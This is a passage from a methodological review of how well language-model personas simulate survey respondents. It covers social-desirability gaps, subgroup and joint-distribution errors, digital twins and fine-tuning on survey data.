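Chapala and colleagues tried four ways of reducing the gap, all of which have some basis in research on people or models:

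- They put questions in the third person ("How would this respondent assess...") and made the language of some more neutral.
- They reversed the question, for instance by asking about agreement that climate change is *unrelated* to severe weather.
- They told the model to value logic and objectivity.
- They promised that nobody would judge the answers and asked for sincerity.

The table shows how much each change increased or reduced the average size of the gap, regardless of direction. It also includes a version that used the third person with no other edits. The reversed questions covered only six topics, so their results have a different baseline.

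| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gap | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| Third person and neutral wording | −0.065 | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Third person only | −0.064 | +0.029 | −0.043 |
| Reversed question | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Appeal to logic | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042 |
| Promise of no judgment | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065 |

The third-person wording reduced the gap by about a fifth for the smaller Llama and a quarter for GPT-4.1 mini, but widened it for the larger Llama. With only nine questions, the choice of topics could explain most of these average effects. The third person on its own reduced the gap more consistently for the smaller Llama and GPT-4.1 mini.

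Survey researchers try to put people at ease by promising not to judge them, but this promise reliably increased GPT-4.1 mini's gap. This is some evidence that the model's bias has a different cause from people's. Chapala and colleagues suggest that mentioning honesty and judgment may make a model treat the question as a test, though they did not check this.

It is also unclear why the third person helps. It may change the task from playing a person to predicting one, which models often do better. If so, the improvement comes from the model's general knowledge of opinion rather than from more realistic simulated people. Chapala and colleagues warn that a closer match may reflect real knowledge of subgroups or "merely outputs shifted toward a plausible target". Because the approved answers are also left-leaning, reducing the gap moves the sample to the right, which can make a total more accurate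 whatever caused the original error.

The researchers also did not test the new wording on real people. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites evidence that models react to wording changes that do not affect human answers, so a reworded prompt may be correcting a quirk of one model. The improvement recurred on most of the same topics in the 2024 ANES. But in a test on ten World Values Survey questions in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, only two questions met the study's standard for reduced bias in all three countries.

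### Results for particular groups

Rewording can improve the match with national results while worsening the match for a particular group. The next table shows how the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the square of the distance defined earlier, changed when GPT-4.1 mini received the third-person version. Negative numbers mean a closer match.

| Topic | Everyone | Extremely liberal | Moderate | Extremely conservative |
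|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting refugees | −0.062 | −0.011 | −0.096 | −0.010 |
| Racial diversity | −0.073 | −0.021 | −0.064 | +0.004 |
| Gay marriage | −0.007 | −0.016 | −0.022 | +0.024 |
| Gender roles | −0.059 | +0.251 | −0.098 | −0.032 |

On gender roles, the national match improved, but the match for extremely liberal people became much worse. Chapala and colleagues did not test the group results for statistical significance, but the pattern resembles a finding in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026). That study's model predicted average opinion on political polling questions best for moderates and less well toward either end of the political spectrum.

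Of the traits given to the personas, only ideology and party made GPT-4.1 mini's simulated groups substantially resemble their real counterparts. Race, gender and churchgoing added little. A researcher using the model to learn what Black or religious Americans think about gay marriage therefore gets an answer that depends mostly on the personas' assigned ideology and party.

Nationally, the same model leaned toward accepting refugees in all three European countries, with a gap of 0.11 in Germany, 0.17 in the Netherlands and 0.39 in Britain. In Singapore, the better of two methods that Lam and colleagues tried with GPT-5.4 still overestimated the national average for acceptance of homosexuality by 0.82 points on a ten-point scale.

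Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Coherence*, used a 20-item questionnaire about the stigma that women experience after an abortion. Their benchmark was a sample of 627 patients at US clinics. They created 627 personas with the same distribution of age, race, education, religion and reproductive history, and had five models, including GPT-5.4, answer the questionnaire for each.

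All five models understated how harshly the women judged themselves. The real average was 50% of the maximum score, while the simulated averages ranged from 17% to 40%. Four models overstated worries about other people's judgment, which averaged 29% in the real sample and 53% with GPT-5.4. These errors run in opposite directions, so they would partly cancel out in a single stigma score.

Black women in the clinic sample worried less about judgment than White women, by 0.40 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Four of the five models reversed this difference. All five correctly gave very religious women higher self-judgment than somewhat religious women, but the difference reached 0.79 points in one model, compared with 0.26 in the clinic sample. All five also gave women with only a high-school education higher isolation than women with some college, while in the clinic sample their isolation was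 lower.

The clinic sample is from an earlier period and its subgroup estimates are imprecise, so a single reversed difference would mean little, but a reversal in four or five models is harder to dismiss. However, the questionnaire measures personal experience, so it doesn't directly measure how well the models simulate opinions on abortion law.

### Answers in people's own words

A model can soften its answers more in open-ended questions than in fixed-choice ones, because it can also choose a kinder tone. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) compared model-written text with human answers from three studies that predated ChatGPT. The model-written answers were more uniform and more positive, especially when sensitive questions asked for descriptions of social groups. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found the same two tendencies in the self-descriptions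 of racial personas.

The study mainly examined real survey participants' use of chatbots. Of the people it surveyed on a popular online research platform, 34% reported having used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. A recent "human" benchmark may therefore contain model-written answers, and a silicon sample could match it partly because the same kind of program wrote both. Answers collected before ChatGPT avoid this problem but may be out of date.

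### People who do not answer

Real respondents can say "don't know", skip a question or end the interview, but simulated respondents usually can't. Chapala and colleagues let the models choose only from the substantive answers and removed the missing answers from the human results before comparing them.

Suppose that 1,000 people are asked a question about a minority group, and 450 give the tolerant answer, 400 give the intolerant one and 150 decline. If the survey leaves out those who declined, its published tolerant share is 450/850, or 53%. But if all 150 held the intolerant view and didn't want to admit it, the true share would be 45%. A simulation that reported 53% would then match the published result while wrongly showing a tolerant majority.

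The ANES questions are a poor test of this problem. Between 12.8% and 13.7% of answers were missing on eight of the ten questions, including the one on health insurance, but only 1.3% were missing on gay marriage. The eight rates are so similar that most of these people probably missed a whole part of the survey rather than avoiding particular topics. The share of missing answers also varied little between groups, so leaving them out probably did not distort the results much. Leaving them out could distort the results on a question that one group avoids more than others.

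When a model refuses to answer as a persona, the people that persona represents would not necessarily refuse too. In the abortion study, four of the five models completed the questionnaire for every persona. Llama 3.1 8B refused at least once for 107 of the 627 personas, and refused all three times for 17. It refused more often for teenagers aged 15 to 18, women who had not finished high school and very religious women. In the real sample, very religious women judged themselves more harshly, so leaving out their answers would make stigma look milder than it is.

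Refusals are rarer in other tasks. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), models with personas rated texts for qualities such as offensiveness. The highest refusal rate was 4.01%, and one model stayed below 0.11% on every task. Researchers can instruct a model to answer "don't know" more often, as Verasight did, but the share of those answers then depends heavily on the number in the prompt.

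### Reported opinion and private opinion

All these comparisons treat the human survey as correct, but it may not be on a sensitive topic. Suppose 40% of people privately support a policy, but 50% tell an interviewer they do, because support is the socially approved answer.

| Simulated support | Error against the survey | Error against private opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 points | 20 points |
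| 50% | 0 points | 10 points |
| 40% | 10 points | 0 points |

The second simulation passes validation even though it is wrong about private opinion, while the third is right but fails. If people and the model both lean toward the approved answer and the model leans further, as in the first row, comparing the model with the survey understates its error.

Researchers can check survey answers about some behaviors against official records. In the 1952 National Election Study, 74% of respondents reported voting, while official turnout was 63%. A simulation that matched the survey would have overstated turnout by 11 points. No such records exist for opinions, so researchers need ways for people to reveal them without being identified as holding them.

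In a list experiment, respondents report how many statements on a list apply to them, but not which ones. A randomly chosen half see only harmless statements, and the rest see the same statements plus a sensitive one. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies. This works if people count honestly and the extra statement does not change their answers to the others.

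Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey after Kenya's 2007 election. The harmless statements were about events such as seeing campaign posters or meeting a politician. One group's list also included "You received money from a party or politician."

| Number of statements that applied | Harmless list | List with the payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 people | 235 people |
| 2 | 235 | 280 |
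| 3 | 72 | 96 |
| 4 | 25 | 30 |
| 5 | – | 12 |
| Average count | 1.73 | 1.93 |

The difference is 1.93 − 1.73 = 0.20, so about 20% had received money. A third group saw a statement about having voted for a party or politician because of a payment, and their counts give an estimate of 23.5%. The share who sold their votes cannot be larger than the share who received money, but each estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points.

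The main weakness of list experiments is their imprecision. Blair and colleagues calculate that a typical list experiment with 2,000 respondents has a standard error of 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for a direct question. It would need about 28,000 respondents to be as precise as the direct question. With 2,000, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if they differ by more than 20 points. A list experiment can therefore provide a rough national benchmark, but rarely one for subgroups.

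No published study appears to have checked simulated answers against the results of a human list experiment. *Hidden Topics* (2026) uses the technique on language models themselves, to look for views that do not appear in their answers to direct questions, so it does not test whether simulated answers match the private views of real people.

Existing list experiments give some idea of how far to trust direct questions. Blair and colleagues combined 264 of them and compared the results with direct answers. With the corrections in their later *Errata*, direct questions understated vote buying by an average of 8.4 points and, in studies that expected overstatement, overstated support for authoritarian governments by an average of 14.2 points. For prejudice based on race, religion or sexual orientation, the average bias was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Direct surveys may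 therefore be a better benchmark on these topics than many researchers assume, and dishonest answers from respondents are unlikely to explain a gap as large as GPT-4.1 mini's on racial diversity.

But an average bias near zero can also result from opposite errors that cancel out. Blair and colleagues note that people may hide racist views in some circles and flaunt them in others. *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) examines how list experiments perform when the approved answer differs between groups, so some people overstate a view while others conceal it. In that case, a survey could give the right national total but the wrong result for both groups. A simulation that matched the survey perfectly would repeat both errors.

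## Do simulated respondents resemble real people across a whole questionnaire?

A simulation can give the right percentages for the whole public and for every group in it, and still produce respondents whose combinations of answers don't resemble any real person's. This can happen because the percentages describe only one question at a time.

### Shuffling the answers

Suppose that four people answer two questions. A researcher then shuffles the answers to the second question among them.

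| Respondent | Raise taxes on the rich? | Tighten gun laws? (real) | Tighten gun laws? (shuffled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No |

Both policies have 50% support before and after the shuffle, so comparing marginal distributions cannot detect the difference. But the correlation between support for the two policies falls from 1 to 0. In the real data, everyone who supports one policy also supports the other. After the shuffle, knowing a person's view on taxes doesn't help predict their view on guns.

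More generally, if a share a of the public supports one policy and a share b supports another, the share that supports both can be anything from

max(0, a + b − 1) to min(a, b).

With 60% and 50% support, between 10% and 50% of the public could support both.

Checking subgroups does not solve this, because shuffling answers only among people in the same group also leaves each group's percentages unchanged. Kumagae and Kaneko point out that most silicon samples have a similar flaw by design, because asking each question in a separate query randomly pairs answers from simulated people with the same description.

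Opinions can still be correlated across the whole sample because groups differ, and here the error can run the other way. Covariance, which measures how far two answers vary together, splits into two parts:

overall covariance = average covariance within groups + covariance of the group averages.

Asking each question in a separate query makes answers to different questions uncorrelated among identical personas. Suppose that two parties are the same size, that 70% of one and 30% of the other support each of two policies, and that the answers are uncorrelated within each party. The correlation between support for the two policies is then 0.04 / 0.25 = 0.16 across the population. If a simulation exaggerates the parties' support to 95% and 5%, the correlation rises to 0.2025 / 0.25 = 0.81, although national support for each policy is still 50%.

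### Predicting one person's answers

One way to test simulated people is to compare each one with the real person whose description the model received. Chen and colleagues did this with four models on ten questions from the General Social Survey and sixteen from the World Values Survey. They also tested simple statistical methods fitted to other respondents' answers, including a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with similar demographics.

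On the American questions, the best language model and the lookup table were both right 58.9% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, was right 62.2% of the time. On the World Values Survey, the lookup table was right 38.8% of the time and the best language model 27.7%.

The models did much better on distributions. When they stated probabilities for the American questions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the simulated and real distributions was 0.011 to 0.023, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. So a model can closely match the distribution of a group's answers and still predict its members' answers no better than a lookup table.

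The statistical methods had an advantage because they learned from thousands of real answers to the same questions. Accuracy is also an imperfect test, because always giving a group's most common answer scores higher than reproducing the group's real disagreements. Chen and colleagues therefore scored the probability that each model gave to the person's real answer. The true probabilities score best on this measure in the long run, but the models still did slightly worse than the lookup table on both surveys.

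Simulated people can predict real people's answers too well when they are too typical of their groups. *Answering the persona, not the person* estimated the average answer of people with each respondent's attributes. Real people's answers had a correlation of 0.436 with this average, compared with 0.586 for people simulated by Gemini and 0.549 for GPT-5-mini.

In a faithful simulation, a real person and the simulated counterpart would have only the expected answer in common. If the estimated averages are accurate, the correlation between their answers would be about 0.436², or 0.19. The actual correlations, 0.28 and 0.26, were higher than this, although they look low, because the simulated respondents departed from the expected answer less often than real people do.

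### Explaining opinions

Political scientists often use surveys to find out which attributes go with which opinions. In a regression, they estimate how much an answer changes with one attribute, such as age, when the other attributes stay the same. Each estimate is called a coefficient.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, compared regressions on real and simulated answers. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo take the role of each of 7,530 ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020 and rate groups such as Muslims, liberals and the Republican Party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The simulated averages put the groups in roughly the right order, and all were within one standard deviation of the real ones. One standard deviation is a loose standard, but someone who checked only the averages would probably have accepted the simulation.

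The regressions were much less accurate. In the simulated data, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from the real ones. In 32% of those cases, or about 15% of all coefficients, the sign was reversed, so an attribute that went with warmer feelings among real people went with colder feelings in the simulation. The results were best for political ideology and much worse for most demographic attributes.

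The simulated answers also varied too little, which matters to researchers who use a simulation to plan a real survey. Bisbee and colleagues took the example of a study testing whether Americans' preference for their own party over the other had grown since 2012. The number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a change is approximately

n ≈ (2.8 × s / d)²,

where d is the size of the change and s is the standard deviation of people's answers.

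| | Change since 2012 (d) | Standard deviation (s) | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 7.8 | 31.4 | 129 |
| Simulated answers | 12.5 | 16.1 | 16 |

The table includes a slight correction for small samples. A researcher who trusted the simulation would recruit 16 people and have only about a 15% chance of detecting the real change.

Models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo can still produce answers that vary too little. When Lam and colleagues simulated Singaporeans with GPT-5.4, the standard deviation of the answers was smaller than the real one on every question, and on average about a quarter of its size.

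Newer models also produce relationships that real people's answers do not show. *Plausible but Not Valid* tested 37 models on a 68-item questionnaire about work, which 263 Lithuanian employees had completed. The researchers looked for indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third. Of seven possible effects that were not statistically significant in the employees' answers, four were significant in the simulated answers.

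The researchers also fitted a statistical model to simulated answers and used it to predict real people's answers. Its predictions were worse than guessing the average for everyone, while the same method fitted to real answers explained 28% of the variation. On an overall score of resemblance to the human data, the best language model reached 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates artificial respondents from the distribution of answers to each question and the correlations between pairs of questions, reached 0.82 without a language model. The real answers of the people being simulated scored 0.89.

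### Opinions that fit together too neatly

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most people form their opinions issue by issue, and that consistent ideologies are mainly found among the politically engaged. Bang, Kim and Min (2026) report in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* that simulated people are much more consistent than real ones. They gave three models the demographics, party and ideology of respondents to American surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the simulations as among real people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation.

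GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced of the three models, gave the most extreme results. But the researchers tested it on only one survey and had it answer all the questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

Correcting every question's distribution to match the national results barely helped. On the survey that all three models answered, it reduced the correlations between unrelated issues from 1.7 to 1.5 times the real level for one model, and from 2.8 to 2.4 times for another.

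Common remedies include a higher temperature, longer life stories and an instruction to avoid party lines. These weakened the correlations, mainly by making the answers more random. Real people mostly give the same answer when an interviewer asks again ten days later. With one model, the personas' answers were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people's, so a simulated survey repeated after ten days would show opinion changing much faster than it really does.

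Bang and colleagues had more success when they gave each persona lasting differences, such as a level of interest in politics and some issues on which the person disagrees with their party. This brought the correlations between answers closer to the real ones without making the answers too random, but the correlations were still less accurate than those from a second human sample.

A method that improves the percentages may not improve the correlations. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making a small model, Phi-3, answer like members of ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. One was a persona prompt, and the other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model trained on Reddit posts from each group. On 193 World Values Survey questions, OpinionGPT's percentages were closer to the real ones than the persona prompt's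 were for eight of the ten groups.

On the pattern of correlations, however, where a perfect score is 1, OpinionGPT scored 0.090 and the persona prompt 0.158. Two random halves of the real sample scored 0.999 against each other. OpinionGPT matched the size of the correlations somewhat better, so neither method was clearly superior, and both were poor. Larger models might do better.

Even a high score on this test would not show that the simulated people were realistic. Williams and colleagues compute it in three steps:

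1. They calculate each group's average answer to every question.
2. For each pair of questions, they calculate the correlation between the averages across groups.
3. They compare the real and simulated correlations, using a further correlation as the score.

Shuffling the answers to each question separately within every group does not change the averages from step 1, so it cannot change the final score. Kumagae and Kaneko prove this and point out that real data shuffled this way would get a perfect score, even though the shuffle has broken every link between answers inside the groups.

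They also tested the program described earlier, which draws each answer at random from the real percentages, this time with separate percentages for each group. It scored 0.994 on the World Values Survey, almost the same as the 0.995 for two halves of the real sample. The score measures whether groups that favor one policy also tend to favor another, but not whether the same people favor both.

### Comparing whole respondents

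Bang and colleagues' correlations would detect a shuffle because they compare the answers of individual people, but they cover only two questions at a time. To test the whole questionnaire, Kumagae and Kaneko measured how much each real person's answers differ from those of the most similar simulated person.

The distance between two people is the average difference between their answers. On a question with ordered options, the difference is the gap between the answers divided by the length of the scale. On other questions, it is 0 if the answers are the same and 1 if they are not. The respondent coverage gap is

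RCG = D(real to simulated) / D(real to other real).

D(real to simulated) is the 95th percentile of the distances from each real person to the nearest simulated person, so 95% of real people are at most this far from a simulated one. If it is 0.25, and the same calculation between real people gives 0.20, the coverage gap is 0.25/0.20 = 1.25. A value near 1 means that the simulation covers real people about as well as a second human sample would.

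The off-support ratio reverses the direction:

OSR = D(simulated to real) / D(real to other real).

It shows whether some simulated people are unlike anyone in the real sample. The two measures give four combinations.

| | Off-support ratio about 1 or lower | Off-support ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage gap about 1** | The simulated people are similar to a second human sample | The simulation covers real people but adds some who resemble nobody |
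| **Coverage gap above 1** | The simulation misses some real people; if the ratio is well below 1, the simulated people cluster around typical ones | The simulation misses some real people and includes some who resemble nobody |

Kumagae and Kaneko used 100 questions each from the American part of the World Values Survey (WVS) and the 2024 ANES. They defined hundreds of groups by up to eight attributes and compared 100 simulated people with 100 real ones in each group. "Corrected" in the next table means they adjusted the simulated answers so that every question had the right distribution within the group.

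| | WVS coverage gap | WVS corrected | WVS off-support | ANES coverage gap | ANES corrected | ANES off-support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.84 | 1.35 | 1.18 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 1.14 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 1.19 | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 1.27 | 1.14 | 1.01 | 1.35 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
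| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.15 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| Independent random answers | 1.16 | – | 0.99 | 1.25 | – | 1.08 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | – | 0.95 | 1.09 | – | 0.98 |
| Second human sample | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

Before correction, all six models covered real people less well than independent random answers did. Gemini, Gemma and Llama produced simulated respondents who were too typical. On the ANES, the other three models also produced respondents who were unlike anyone in the real sample.

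This comparison was unfair to the models because the random answers came from each group's real percentages, which the models did not have. The corrected figures remove most of that advantage and are slightly better than those for random answers, so the models' answers do have some realistic links between them. But a coverage gap of 1.13 to 1.23 remained even after every percentage was corrected, and the copula did better than any of the models.

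Adding simulated people improves coverage slowly by making it more likely that one of them resembles any given real person. With 10,000 simulated people in each World Values Survey group, the coverage gap for three of the models was still 1.09 to 1.13, while random answers had reached 1.00. Kumagae and Kaneko estimate that these models would need at least 500,000 simulated people per group to reach 1.

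With some changes, the models matched or beat random answers. Including all of a simulated person's earlier answers in each prompt, instead of at most three, reduced the coverage gap for every model on both surveys. Gemma 4 12B then had a significantly smaller gap than random answers on the World Values Survey (1.11 against 1.16), as did Llama 3.3 70B on the ANES (1.16 against 1.27).

Stronger models also helped on the ANES. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had coverage gaps of 1.26 and 1.25, slightly below the 1.27 for random answers on the same groups. GPT-5.4 nano also reached 1.25 when it had more time to reason. But the stronger models simulated even more typical people than the cheaper versions did, and none of these changes did as well as the copula. Newer models and digital twins built from interviews might do better, but this study did not include them.

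### Answers that nobody gives

Some simulated samples lack whole categories of people. Doudkin, whose comparison with no-persona queries appears above, also paired each answer option with each model that answered the question, which gave 128 pairs. In 66 of them, none of up to 500 simulated people chose the option.

Some of the missing answers were common among real respondents. In the real survey, 22% of Americans had visited an emergency room, but two of the five models produced no one who had. Two of three models produced no German who named immigration as an important issue, although 23% of real Germans did. None of the five models produced anyone who had recently married, had a child or been a victim of a crime.

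Chance could explain why no simulated respondent reported some of the rarest experiences. The 500 simulated Americans had only 120 different descriptions, and those with the same description gave nearly identical answers. Only 2.5% of real people had recently had a child, so even 120 independent people would include no recent parents about 5% of the time. For emergency-room visits, the same calculation gives a probability of practically zero. More likely, the model gave each persona the most likely answer, which was "no" because most people in almost every group have not visited an emergency room.

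The average error can hide this problem. If 4% of real people say they have been victims of crime and no simulated person does, the error for that option is only 4 points. But a researcher who wanted to know how crime victims differ from other people would have no simulated victims to study.

When Doudkin asked for probabilities instead of ticked answers, every option was represented. This is a low bar, because an option counts as represented if its probability is above zero. A 22% chance of having visited an emergency room also does not settle whether a simulated person visited one, so Doudkin used the probabilities to draw each answer at random and produce complete sets of answers.

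Doudkin then tested these sets by shuffling the probabilities for each option among the simulated people. If the personas had produced realistic combinations of answers, shuffling should have made the combinations less realistic. For life events, it did so only slightly. With all three models, shuffling moved the combinations closer to the real ones for media use but further from them for political activity on social media. The personas therefore added little reliable information about which answers go together.

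### Which uses need realistic combinations?

Researchers do not need the joint structure to estimate the share of the public that supports a policy, rank issues by importance, or report one group's answer to one question. These uses need accurate percentages for the relevant population or group, which a shuffle would not affect.

Explaining attitudes with a regression requires data that capture how opinions and attributes vary together. Finding voter segments requires this too. For example, a campaign might look for people who want both higher taxes on the rich and less immigration. If simulated people follow their party on everything, this segment will seem much smaller than it is, and the campaign may decide it is not worth pursuing.

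Some headline figures also depend on how people's answers to different questions are related. A poll of likely voters, for example, combines each person's choice of candidate with their chance of voting. Suppose two candidates each have 50% support and 60% of the public will vote. If both candidates' supporters are equally likely to vote, the result is a tie. If 70% of one candidate's supporters vote and 50% of the other's do, the first candidate wins by 58% to 42%. A simulation could match overall support and overall turnout exactly and still predict the wrong result.

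Other uses fall in between. A pilot study may need only the direction of a relationship, which the models in *Plausible but Not Valid* generally got right. Planning the size of a survey also requires the right strength of relationship and spread of answers. A researcher who only needs to know how strongly two opinions go together may not need simulated people. Bang and colleagues cite work by Ma and Powell in which language models predicted such relationships fairly well.

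## Do more data, training or statistical correction repair subgroup errors?

Researchers can try to repair a simulation by giving the model more information about each person, by training it on past surveys, or by asking some real people the same question and using their answers to correct the result. So far, training has improved results most evenly across groups. Correcting with real answers is the most dependable way to fix a national total, but it does little for small groups.

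### More information about each person

A model given only a short list of demographic attributes can't distinguish between two Republicans of the same age, race and gender, but a long interview with each might make that possible. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an automated interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and views. They put each person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

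The same people answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart. They repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time, while their simulated counterparts matched the original answers 68.85% of the time. Park and colleagues divide the second figure by the first to get a normalized accuracy of 0.85. Personas with only age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. After the researchers removed 80% of each transcript, the score was still 0.79.

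Park and colleagues also found that interviews narrowed the gaps between the groups simulated most and least accurately, by both race and political ideology, compared with using demographics alone. The gap between men and women was fairly small with every method.

Park and colleagues revised *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* in April 2026 and renamed it *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. In the new version, normalized accuracy was 83% with interviews, 82% with long questionnaires, 86% with both and 74% with demographics alone. Questionnaires are much cheaper to collect than interviews, and they are the basis of Twin-2K-500, a public dataset with over 500 answers from each of more than 2,000 Americans. Its creators reported that digital twins built from those answers were 72% accurate on questions held back for testing, which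 is 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again.

### What these scores can hide

Normalized accuracy, which divides a simulation's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers, can be higher for a group whose answers the simulation predicts less accurately. Suppose members of group A repeat their own answers 90% of the time and the simulation matches them 72% of the time, for a score of 0.80. Members of group B repeat theirs 70% of the time and the simulation matches them 63% of the time, for a score of 0.90. Group B has the higher score even though the simulation gets more of its members' answers wrong.

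The score also doesn't show the direction of the errors. Suppose that 70% of a group support a policy and the simulation is right about 85% of its members. If half of the errors turn supporters into opponents and half do the reverse, simulated support is still 70%. If every error turns an opponent into a supporter, it is 85%. The error in a group's percentage can be as large as the share of wrong answers, so an accuracy of 68.85% allows an error of up to 31 points. When people change their own answers two weeks later, the changes usually mostly cancel out. A simulation can therefore match people's individual answers almost as well as a second interview would, and still be much worse at estimating what the group thinks.

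Each twin needs a real person, so subgroup estimates would also be limited by sample size even if every twin answered exactly as its human would. A group that makes up 2% of the public would have about 21 members among Park's 1,052 participants, giving a margin of error of about 21 points.

### A harder test for digital twins

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared the Twin-2K-500 twins with simpler personas, which the first test of the twins had not done. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the original participants, covering 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. To measure accuracy, they divided the average gap between twin and human answers by the length of the answer scale and subtracted the result from one. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' for each outcome.

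| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (the model answers for everyone) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic attributes | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Using the full set of answers barely improved accuracy over using demographics alone, but it did help the model rank people. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas might put both at 3, while full twins might put them at 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point per person, but only the twins rank the two people correctly.

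A correlation of 0.197 is still low. Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but calculated them across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by giving popular answers. To compare groups, a researcher needs the model to predict which people hold a view, which is harder.

The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Their answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This may partly explain why they were more accurate for moderates, since answers near the middle of the scale are closest to those of people who also answer near the middle.

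Peng and colleagues also found that full twins answered more like demographic personas than like the real people they simulated, which they see as evidence of stereotyping. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were an average distance of 0.132 from the personas' answers and 0.252 from the people's. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because people don't always repeat their own answers, so even an excellent twin's answers would sometimes differ from the person's.

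Columbia DAPLab, a research group that worked on the twins, reports that richer persona descriptions can bias simulated results in a progressive direction, which would especially distort estimates for conservatives. Verasight's twins did not reliably improve when given more information.

Peng and colleagues got their main results from GPT-4.1. They also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with less randomness in its answers. Models released since the study might do better.

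### Training on how groups answered

Researchers can fine-tune how a model uses a simple description of people instead of describing them in more detail. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 survey questions and about 70,000 pairs, each linking a group to its distribution of answers. They trained models on 22 groups using 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and kept 133 from the General Social Survey for testing.

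During training, the model reads a group's description and a question and gives a probability for each answer. The training then adjusts the model to reduce

loss = Σ pᵢ × log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the real share of the group that chose answer i and qᵢ is the model's probability for it. If a group is divided 70% to 30%, a model that answers 70% and 30% has a loss of 0, while one that answers 95% and 5% has a loss of 0.32. Always giving the majority's answer would score very badly.

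Suh and colleagues tested the models on Pew questions about topics that were not in the training data, measuring error as the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and people's answers. They report 32% to 46% less error than the best alternative, though the averages they list for four models give reductions of 32% to 40%. For the largest model, Llama 3 70B, the distance fell from 0.138 to 0.094. It would be about 0.031 for a second human sample and 0.178 if the answers were split equally among the options. The trained models improved by a similar amount on the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs.

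The improvement was also fairly even across groups. The next table gives results for the smallest model, Llama 2 7B. The last column shows the share of the distance between the untrained model and a second human sample that training removed.

| Group | Before training | After training | Second human sample | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 0.185 | 0.096 | 0.023 | 55% |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.195 | 0.115 | 0.013 | 44% |
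| High-school graduates | 0.144 | 0.092 | 0.017 | 41% |
| Very conservative | 0.208 | 0.107 | 0.026 | 56% |
| Moderate | 0.151 | 0.094 | 0.016 | 42% |
| Very liberal | 0.202 | 0.111 | 0.025 | 51% |

Suh and colleagues list errors for 19 groups, which ranged from 0.144 to 0.208 before training and from 0.092 to 0.115 afterwards. The groups with the largest initial errors mostly improved the most. SubPOP's training data contained no age groups, but the model still closed an average of 45% of the gap for them, compared with 47% for the groups it was trained on.

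This could have happened because the model's answers moved closer to average American opinion, without it learning anything about groups. Suh and colleagues tested this possibility by giving the model the wrong group's description. The trained model's answers for one level of education matched those of people with a similar level better than those of people with a very different level, as real answers do. The untrained model showed no such pattern.

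These are the best results for groups from any of the three remedies, but the remaining errors are large. For people aged 65 or over, the trained model's error was almost nine times that of a second human sample. Suh and colleagues estimate that one of their models would need 25 times as much training data, or about 80,000 questions, to reduce its average error to 0.07. They also leave open whether the method works for combinations of attributes, such as Black Republicans, or as opinions change over time.

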